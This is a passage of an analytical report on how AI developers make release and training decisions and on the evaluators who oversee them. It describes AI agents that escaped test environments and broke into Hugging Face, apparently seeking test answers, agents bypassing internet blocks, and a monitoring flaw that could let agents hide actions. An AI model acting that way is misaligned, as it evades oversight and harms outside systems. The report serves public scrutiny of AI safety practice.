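Comparing each company's risk with everyone else's can also excuse all of them at once. If five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.6 percent. Any one of them could truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce that chance by less than two percentage points. If all five continue for that reason, the public faces the full 9.6 percent risk.

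The argument adapts too easily to a company's position. A developer in front can say it must stay there to set standards, one behind can say it needs to catch up to have influence, and one in the middle can say that stopping would change nothing. Anthropic's first condition limits this by requiring a clear leader to wait, but a lead allows only a short wait. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose its lead in a three-month delay, and its duty to wait would end before then, once it was no longer clearly ahead.

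An executive who relies on the argument could make it easier to test by stating beforehand which rival is the danger, what evidence would change the decision, and what safety benefit the company expects from continuing. If the benefit hasn't appeared a year later, the argument has failed for that company.

The argument that a company would lose too much by stopping alone doesn't fit short delays well, because developers have made them without an agreement. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The argument is more plausible for a year-long pause.

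### Slowing down together

Longer pauses would need coordination, which Amodei asked for in "We Must Pace the Frontier", a September 2026 essay. He proposed outside evaluators inside each developer, agreement between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. This fits the company's reasoning, since it would lose little ground to rivals by hosting an evaluator but could lose a lot through a long pause.

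Altman endorsed the idea. But according to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that a company can hold back a model without waiting for others. Amodei was worried about a different case, in which one company sees a danger and its rivals don't.

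Each man's position also suits his company. A slowdown that bound every company equally would help leaders such as Anthropic stay ahead of companies trying to catch up, such as Meta. But it could also cost Anthropic revenue, so Amodei's proposal isn't simply self-serving.

Such disagreement is a problem for promises that depend on every company. Anthropic's second condition requires strong evidence that *all* relevant competitors are careful, so one company that refuses to be careful, or keeps its safety work secret, can release Anthropic from the duty to match the others. A promise to match most competitors, or the most careful one, would still apply if one company refused.

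In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei called for legislation that would mandate testing, control the pace of development, and let regulators block training as well as releases. A law that applied to every US developer would remove the fear of losing ground to a careless American rival. But Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months, so a one-year slowdown could erase it, and US developers could then cite the same fear about Chinese rivals.

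## Records of release and training decisions

Developers decide for themselves when to release a model and when to stop training one, unless a law like the one Amodei wants takes effect. Outsiders learn about those decisions mostly from employees who talk to reporters, from the companies' own posts and, since November 2026, from a lawsuit by California. Some of these accounts describe hurried tests and missed warnings, and others describe pauses that delayed the developer's work and cost it money.

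### Hurried tests and late reports, 2022 to 2025

In late 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models first, but Microsoft went ahead without its approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI forecaster, told the New York Times about the test in June 2024. A Microsoft spokesman denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed after publication that it had and that the board hadn't reviewed it. Keach Hagey later reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's directors weren't told of the breach during a six-hour meeting, and that one of them learned of it from an employee on the way out.

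Nobody had asked for an assessment in this case, so no assessor reached a slanted conclusion. Microsoft had a reason to hurry because it was preparing to challenge Google in search, but an outsider could not have told haste from a simple oversight. OpenAI, by contrast, spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 between finishing its training in August 2022 and releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI had no close rival then, so it lost little ground by waiting.

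OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to the Washington Post, staff had one week to run the catastrophic risk tests that OpenAI had promised in its new safety framework, and the company invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team told the Post that the week was enough to finish the tests, but that the schedule was tight and the company was rethinking its approach.

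That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that an analysis finished after the launch had found GPT-4o too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. OpenAI's August system card rated the model's persuasiveness as a medium risk, a level at which its framework allowed release. If the Journal's sources meant the same result, a slower test might have led to the same decision. The order of events is more worrying than the rating, because once a company has set a launch date that upstages Google and invited its staff to celebrate, a tester with a bad result has to ask it to cancel the launch and the celebration.

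In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to test models, down from months in the past. Some of those testing o3, OpenAI's next model, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

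Automation can fit the same amount of testing into fewer days, but Britain's AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks for its automated tests alone, and automation doesn't shorten the search for abilities that nobody has thought to test for. When METR published its o3 results under its own name, it wrote that it had done the work in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, which gives some support to the report of shorter testing.

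In 2025, Google and xAI were late in publishing their safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and gave free users access within days. It said it had tested the model and hadn't published a card because the release was experimental. It published a short card on 16 April. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking a promise of openness it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments.

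xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of its chatbot had posted antisemitic messages. It published no system card. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called this "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous abilities, but xAI didn't publish results until 20 August. The critics worked for xAI's competitors, and Barak's employer had itself released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, on the ground that the model wasn't among the most advanced. Still, their complaint didn't depend on anyone's honesty, because anyone could see that the report was missing. Outsiders couldn't see whether xAI or Google had tested carefully before the release.

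OpenAI also delayed a model in July 2025, when Altman announced that its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and alter, would not come out the following week as planned. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* quotes his reason, that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". It was the second delay that summer, and OpenAI released the model on 5 August. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a last check is unusually valuable. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since the Chinese company Moonshot had just released a strong open-weight model that OpenAI's would have to match. The stated reason is more credible because OpenAI published a paper alongside the model on what happened when its researchers deliberately trained it to be dangerous.

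### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Hundreds of agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for answers to the test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later.

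Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool warned OpenAI on 27 June, before the attack, of suspicious activity by agents under test. The on-call staff investigated and decided not to stop the evaluation, which is the most important decision here. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents access the internet without permission. OpenAI published both facts in a technical report on 26 August and conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

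Hindsight can lead us to judge the on-call staff too harshly. A fair judgement would require knowing how many harmless alerts they handled that month and what they knew about the earlier escapes. The report also does not establish that they kept the test going to meet a deadline. Executives reportedly answered earlier complaints about monitoring by saying that tests had to move fast, which is more direct evidence of pressure for speed.

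OpenAI had also limited its monitoring before any alert reached the staff on call. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated on monitoring the work it considered riskiest and hadn't monitored every test in which models used tools. It now estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A company short of computing power would save a lot of it by monitoring less, though OpenAI hasn't said that it limited monitoring for this reason.

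Under the practice that applied on 27 June, a test kept running while staff were uncertain whether an alert was real. The company has since reversed this. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The new rule also protects an employee who stops a test over a false alert, since that employee has only followed instructions.

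The attack is better documented than any of the earlier cases, mainly because the victim, Hugging Face, had its own records and no reason to protect OpenAI. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. It later added the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, listed several things that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. OpenAI did report some embarrassing findings, such as that its training had at times rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

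Accounts differ on who first noticed the intrusion. Freedman and Hadfield write that OpenAI says both it and Hugging Face noticed it. California's attorney general writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. If the second version is right, OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack at any point in the roughly two and a half days it lasted.

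### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing after it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and misled the public about how closely it supervised the tests. Rijo (2026) points out in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* that the state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", the usual wording for facts that a plaintiff doesn't know directly.

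Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". According to Rijo, Bonta adds that the company has publicly reported only 27 such incidents. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, the public has heard of about a third of them at most. How serious the rest were depends on what OpenAI counted, since such a list could include both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a hospital's computer systems.

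Bonta's office blurred that difference in a press release that called the attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". Rijo found that the complaint describes only some of the 80 as attacks on outsiders. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. Vague descriptions can help a developer make a list of failures sound trivial or help a prosecutor make it sound alarming.

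The evidence of a commercial motive is thin so far. Rijo describes several paragraphs on OpenAI's growth, including the 2017 internal message "Making the money for us sounds great and all", the creation of a profit-making subsidiary, and $40 billion from the investor SoftBank. These show that OpenAI wanted to make money, but they don't connect that wish to the decision of 27 June or to the gaps in monitoring. A message in which a manager refused to repair the test environment because of a launch date would make that connection. If such a message exists, the state could obtain it, since each side in a lawsuit has the right to demand the other's documents.

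That right matters because Bonta says OpenAI has withheld information. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the complaint describes the company's answer to subpoenas as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had dealt constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He told the Associated Press that since July OpenAI had, among other things, published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

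Pusateri is right that OpenAI isn't alone. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models broke into real systems during tests. According to TheWrap, Bonta told an audience in September that he was examining Anthropic too. But this is a weak defence, because when competition rewards speed, every developer would be expected to skimp on the same precautions. OpenAI would have a better defence if it could show that its test environment was as secure as the best in the industry and that its staff handled warnings as quickly.

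OpenAI and Bonta also describe the attack in ways that suit them. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the world and evidence of what highly capable agents can now do without proper safeguards, which makes its model sound powerful. Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blames a flawed test environment, making the company sound careless. Both accounts can be true, since the agents might not have escaped if the environment had been stronger or the model weaker.

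Bonta may want to show that he can be tough on OpenAI, because he holds elected office and, according to KQED, had earlier reached an agreement with the company linked to its conversion into a for-profit. In The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he repeats the accusation about growth and speed from a newsletter to the public. California, however, has a financial reason to leave AI companies alone. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI companies had helped turn a state deficit into a surplus, and that half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that California attracted in 2026 was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

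The state asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question and to change its testing. Unlike the penalty alone, those orders could change how much the company gains from hurrying.

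### Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the attack, OpenAI first halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted each run once it was secured. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

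OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued during the pause. OpenAI therefore kept its current income while losing time on future models.

OpenAI announced the pause after the harm was done and publicly known, when it had strong reasons to look careful. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the announcement came days after Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, and while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

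Anthropic had also slowed down. In July it found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield write that a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet and nobody noticed the intrusions when they happened. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted cyber evaluations run with outside parties and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It told Axios it used the time to install real-time monitoring and make its test environments more secure. Nolan (2026) compared Anthropic's response with OpenAI's in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

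If those pauses began soon after the July discovery, some were already in force when Anthropic was telling the public that it had no need to slow down. The pauses and the statements may be compatible, because Anthropic had argued that growing abilities alone didn't call for a pause as long as it followed its safety rules, and it could stop work to repair a leaky test environment without giving up that view. The company may also not have wanted to announce a slowdown shortly before its stock-market listing. A developer may do more for safety than it admits, because customers and investors can take caution as a sign of trouble. METR, an outside group, agreed to review Anthropic's incidents and may be able to check some of this account.

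OpenAI announced another pause after an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever these involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which only OpenAI could judge. By 18 November it was describing how it trains its most advanced models without live internet access, so at least some of the work had presumably resumed.

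The September pause was broader than the August one and, according to the Press Trust of India, followed a much smaller event. OpenAI may have become more careful, but it also had more to lose by continuing. By September, several states and members of Congress were asking questions, and an escape that would have gone almost unnoticed in May was a serious embarrassment.

### Models that developers held back

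OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model before the model had harmed anyone. On 7 August 2026 the company said that Astra might reach the critical level for cyberattacks in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which was still in the news.

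On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the highest threshold. Two days later it began releasing the model, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers. Crossing the threshold led to stronger safeguards but didn't prevent a release, which came less than four weeks after the first public warning. Since OpenAI had never announced a launch date, outsiders can't tell how much the crossing delayed Astra.

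OpenAI's own staff judged the safeguards good enough, based partly on tests they had designed. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone made ten such attempts on Astra and each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI has other filters behind these refusals, so the real figure should be lower. In another test, modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model that does well on a test based on a known failure can still fail in other ways.

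A company can take its time over a danger that made the news and still rush its work on another. OpenAI spent weeks on cyber risk, but the delay didn't help every outside tester. SecureBio's biological tests still lost one of their five agreed days.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. A developer that cared only about speed could have explained such a result away, so the decision is good evidence that internal assessors can sometimes stop a product. It is less clear how much the company gave up. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, and Gray Swan has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI seems to have dropped one version and not the whole line.

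Meta's delay of a Muse model is harder to assess. Mark Zuckerberg cited it in September when he played down the need for an industry-wide slowdown. By then, Meta had disclosed that one of its models had broken into real systems during a test, so the delay may have been a response to harm already done. In his remark, Zuckerberg didn't say which tests worried Meta's staff or what they changed before going ahead.

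Anthropic postponed its next model's training in November, the clearest example of a developer acting without a specific accident to prompt it. Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down since September, so his reputation could have suffered if his own company didn't. He had also just raised a great deal of money, which made a short wait easier to afford.

### The cases together

In the table, the third column concerns whether the public already knew of the danger or the failure when the developer made the decision.

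| Decision | Had harm already happened? | Did the public already know? | How the account became public | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India, 2022 | None known | No | A former employee, then Microsoft | Little until Microsoft confirmed it |
| One week of risk tests for GPT-4o, 2024 | None known | No | Unnamed staff | The launch date, not the tests |
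| Days of testing for o3, 2025 | None known | No | Unnamed testers | METR's account of its own work |
| Late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | None known | No | Anyone could see it | The dates, not the tests |
| No safety report with Grok 4, 2025 | Yes, offensive posts by an earlier version | Yes | Anyone could see it | The dates, not the tests |
| OpenAI delays an open-weight model, 2025 | No | No | Altman's post | The delay, and part of the reason |
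| OpenAI continues a test after the alert of 27 June 2026 | Agents had already escaped | No | OpenAI's report | The attack that followed, through Hugging Face |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer 2026 | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's post | Very little |
| OpenAI delays Astra, August 2026 | Not by Astra | Yes, from the July attack | OpenAI and the press | The release date, not the original plan |
| Anthropic pauses training environments, summer 2026 | Yes | Probably | Anthropic's post | Perhaps some of it, through METR |
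| OpenAI pauses work with tools, September 2026 | Yes, in earlier incidents | Partly | OpenAI's report | Very little |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not by this model | Yes, from earlier incidents | A newspaper report | That the October release didn't happen |
| Meta delays a Muse model, 2026 | Possibly | Possibly | Zuckerberg's remark | Very little |
| Anthropic postpones training, November 2026 | No specific incident | Yes, from earlier incidents | Amodei's statement | Very little so far |

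Employees and testers exposed most of the short tests, while the developers announced most of the pauses. Employees have little reason to risk their jobs to tell a reporter that a test went well, and companies have little reason to disclose that they gave testers too few days. The exceptions are useful because they go against the source's interest or the press's usual habits. OpenAI published its own missed alert, and a newspaper broke the news that OpenAI had shelved a model.

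Nobody can work out from such a list how often developers hurry. Suppose a developer makes 100 decisions and hurries 60 of them, a third of the hurried ones leak, and the developer announces a quarter of the 40 careful ones. The public then hears of 20 hurried decisions and 10 careful ones. It would hear of the same numbers if the developer had hurried only 20 decisions, all of which leaked, and had announced an eighth of the 80 careful ones.

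The list is not a sound basis for ranking the companies either. OpenAI appears most often, for both haste and restraint, but it is large, many of its former employees talk to the press, and it published a long report on its own failure. A developer with no public reports and staff who don't talk to the press would hardly appear, however it behaved.

The records support some narrower conclusions. Testers at OpenAI have had much less time to evaluate some models than they had for GPT-4. Developers have also accepted delays, and at least once given up a planned release, because of what their own assessors found. But the broadest pauses came after AI agents had broken into someone else's systems and the public had heard about it. The companies may have paused because they were embarrassed or because they learned something from the attacks that their tests hadn't shown.

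A complete record would be more informative than more leaks or announcements. For every major model, a developer could register the planned release date and the number of testing days it had promised each evaluator, and later add the number of days it gave and any unfinished tests. The record would then include careful and careless decisions alike. If the two incident counts in California's complaint are correct and comparable, they give a first indication of how much a voluntary record can leave out.

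## Contracts between developers and outside evaluators

An outside evaluator could keep a record of promised testing days and unfinished tests, but its contract with the developer may forbid it to publish one. OpenAI tells evaluators to keep even the terms of their contracts confidential, though it has published some of those terms in excerpts attached to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). On 16 November 2026, the company signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will assess its models from inside, with access to some internal systems. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of most of the work, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Transluce's part.

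| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and, under a preliminary agreement, weaknesses in the system that monitors AI agents |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after the later stages of training |
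| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to help find and fix faults |

Apollo's team is the only one with a published size and schedule, six people for four months.

### Who chooses the evaluator and the question

OpenAI chose all four evaluators. METR and Apollo had also tested its o3 model in 2025, according to answers OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute (2025). A developer may invite the same evaluators back because they are good at the work or because they are easy to work with. Outsiders can't tell which, because evaluators who are never invited have no reports to compare.

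Developers also influence which questions evaluators answer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body, describes outside assessment largely as a way to confirm developers' own evaluations and safety claims. Apollo's assignment fits that description. It will check four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert human control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Any of these claims could be false, with serious consequences, but Apollo isn't assigned to look for other dangers, such as a model's skill with pathogens.

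METR has more freedom, because it can set its own priorities and pursue whatever it finds within the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI chose its largest run, which is a sensible place to look, but METR would miss a problem that arose only in a smaller one.

Evaluators can test a model without the developer's invitation if anyone can download it. METR lists 22 risk assessments on its website since March 2023 and labels 19 of them as partnerships. The other three, all from 2025, cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese developers that let anyone download many of their models.

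### Who pays the evaluator

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. This rule stops a developer from buying one reassuring report, but it doesn't remove the fear of losing the next contract, which biases the auditor in DeAngelo's model. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that small evaluators may come to rely on one developer's regular contracts, hold its shares, or hope to work there later.

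METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. It took none from OpenAI for its inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, according to CNBC (2026), and is funded mainly by donations. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. CNBC reports that it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If METR spent $400,000 a year on each of 50 people, $71 million would cover its payroll for about three and a half years. If the money isn't tied to particular results, that is long enough for METR to survive losing a donor it had annoyed.

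An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on a developer's payments, but its donors can gain some influence over it. A donor who fears AI may lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding little danger, and one who has invested in Anthropic may be happier with a harsh report on OpenAI. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't rule out money from outside investors.

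METR has disclosed some personal ties as well. According to NPR, it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI and described herself in Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* as one of the company's most openly critical employees. Readers might suspect her of bias for or against OpenAI. An evaluator would have difficulty hiring only people with no such history. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies.

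Little in METR's published work suggests that it favours Anthropic. In November 2026 it reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, and some politicians and campaigners responded by calling for new regulation. METR could still have a general bias towards alarm, which would make its reports on every developer too worrying.

Developers pay METR no fees, but the access they give it still affects its income. When METR (2025) appealed for funding, it described each of its main lines of work as feeding directly into risk management by companies and risk tracking by governments. Donors would probably give less to an evaluator if no developer gave it access, so a developer could reduce METR's income by withdrawing access.

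Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator directly. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from government or a shared pool.

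On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no reward should depend on its findings. Accenture doesn't appear to meet the second condition. Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Faculty's assessors have the same parent company as the people who sell Claude services, even if the two groups never deal with each other, and that company would lose business if a harsh report drove customers away.

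Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, since its owners gave up a great deal of money. But its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### What evaluators may see

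In 2025, OpenAI by default gave outside testers only models that it intended for the public or considered ready for use. It gave some testers more access when the question they were studying required it. Versions with fewer safeguards let testers measure abilities that refusals would hide, and access to a model's written reasoning let them look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

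For other facts, evaluators relied on the company's word. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's assessment of GPT-5, and the answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. METR couldn't check every answer, but a specific written answer is still better than none because a later investigator can disprove it if it is false.

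Sometimes an evaluator reviews the developer's method without running its own tests. In one experiment, OpenAI trained its open-weight model to be dangerous. Few outsiders had the computing power and expertise to repeat the experiment, so the company asked evaluators to criticise its methods over several weeks. It changed parts of the training in response, and published which recommendations it had rejected and why. Such reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment, but would have trouble catching a false report of its results.

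Evaluators working inside a developer can find flaws that nobody could find by sending questions to a released model. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. They could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them, and they used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions.

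Apollo's team will get the relevant code and datasets, records of training runs, and access to question models at intermediate stages of training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, this access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable.

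Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the agreements far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides whom to approve. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

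The restriction on interviews matters most when only a few people know about a problem. Suppose 40 employees worked on a training run and three of them know that something went wrong. Even if OpenAI picked eight of the 40 at random for interviews, there would be a 50 percent chance of missing all three. A manager who instead picked colleagues likely to be reassuring could make that chance much higher. The three could still come forward, but OpenAI would find out. In October it had dismissed two researchers who say they lost their jobs because of their contact with evaluators.

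OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved. The company also has a legitimate reason for caution, since an evaluator who works with several developers could carry secrets between them. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step, but according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, it believes that a truly independent evaluation requires the same access an employee has.

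Amodei had made the same pledge for Anthropic before Altman did, and as written it is broader than Apollo's agreement. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees, but that many details were still undecided. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Anthropic would name more evaluators within weeks. By October Anthropic was discussing a pilot of some "elements" of the plan with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money. In November TecnoAndroid wrote that OpenAI seemed to be the first to put the idea into practice. However, Anthropic had outside reviewers before the pledge, and METR lists four reviews of the company's risk reports and monitoring between October 2025 and May 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether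 Anthropic's evaluators will see more than OpenAI's until Anthropic publishes the terms of its new arrangements.

### What evaluators may publish

Under the 2025 contract excerpts, an evaluator could publish its work for research or education, but only after submitting it to OpenAI and getting written approval. OpenAI's confidential information included the output of any model it hadn't released by the proposed publication date, and anything the evaluator had made or discovered using that model.

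If an evaluator discovers that a model OpenAI plans to release would help with a pathogen, the evidence is confidential while a public warning could still affect the release. After the release, the model's output is no longer confidential, but the evaluator still needs approval to publish. Output from an early version or one without safeguards stays confidential if OpenAI never releases that version. One contract excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the company will have replaced the model several times.

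OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular that it approved. But the printed clause doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing approval. In 2025 the company therefore had something close to a veto over publication, even if it never used it to suppress a bad result.

Later arrangements gave evaluators more freedom, though not steadily.

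| Arrangement | What the developer could keep out | What readers could learn about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's excerpts, November 2025 | The whole report, by refusing approval | Nothing without OpenAI's permission |
| METR's report on four developers, May 2026 | Evidence that wasn't already public | That the developers approved such evidence but had no editorial control |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | Only that OpenAI could redact, because the evaluators couldn't disclose redactions on their own |
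| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | Some information | Whether a redaction mattered to METR's conclusions |
| Apollo's agreement, November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence | How redactions affect Apollo's conclusions |

The May report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which also received a private report, according to METR. OpenAI received a 61-page review of its monitoring, but the public received only the summary. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness next time. METR had more freedom in the Hugging Face inquiry, which it finished the same month after two of its staff and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI over six days. METR's report on the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except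 where noted, so readers know roughly how much to worry about what is missing.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI therefore has a large say in how much of the supporting evidence the public sees, though it can't veto Apollo's findings.

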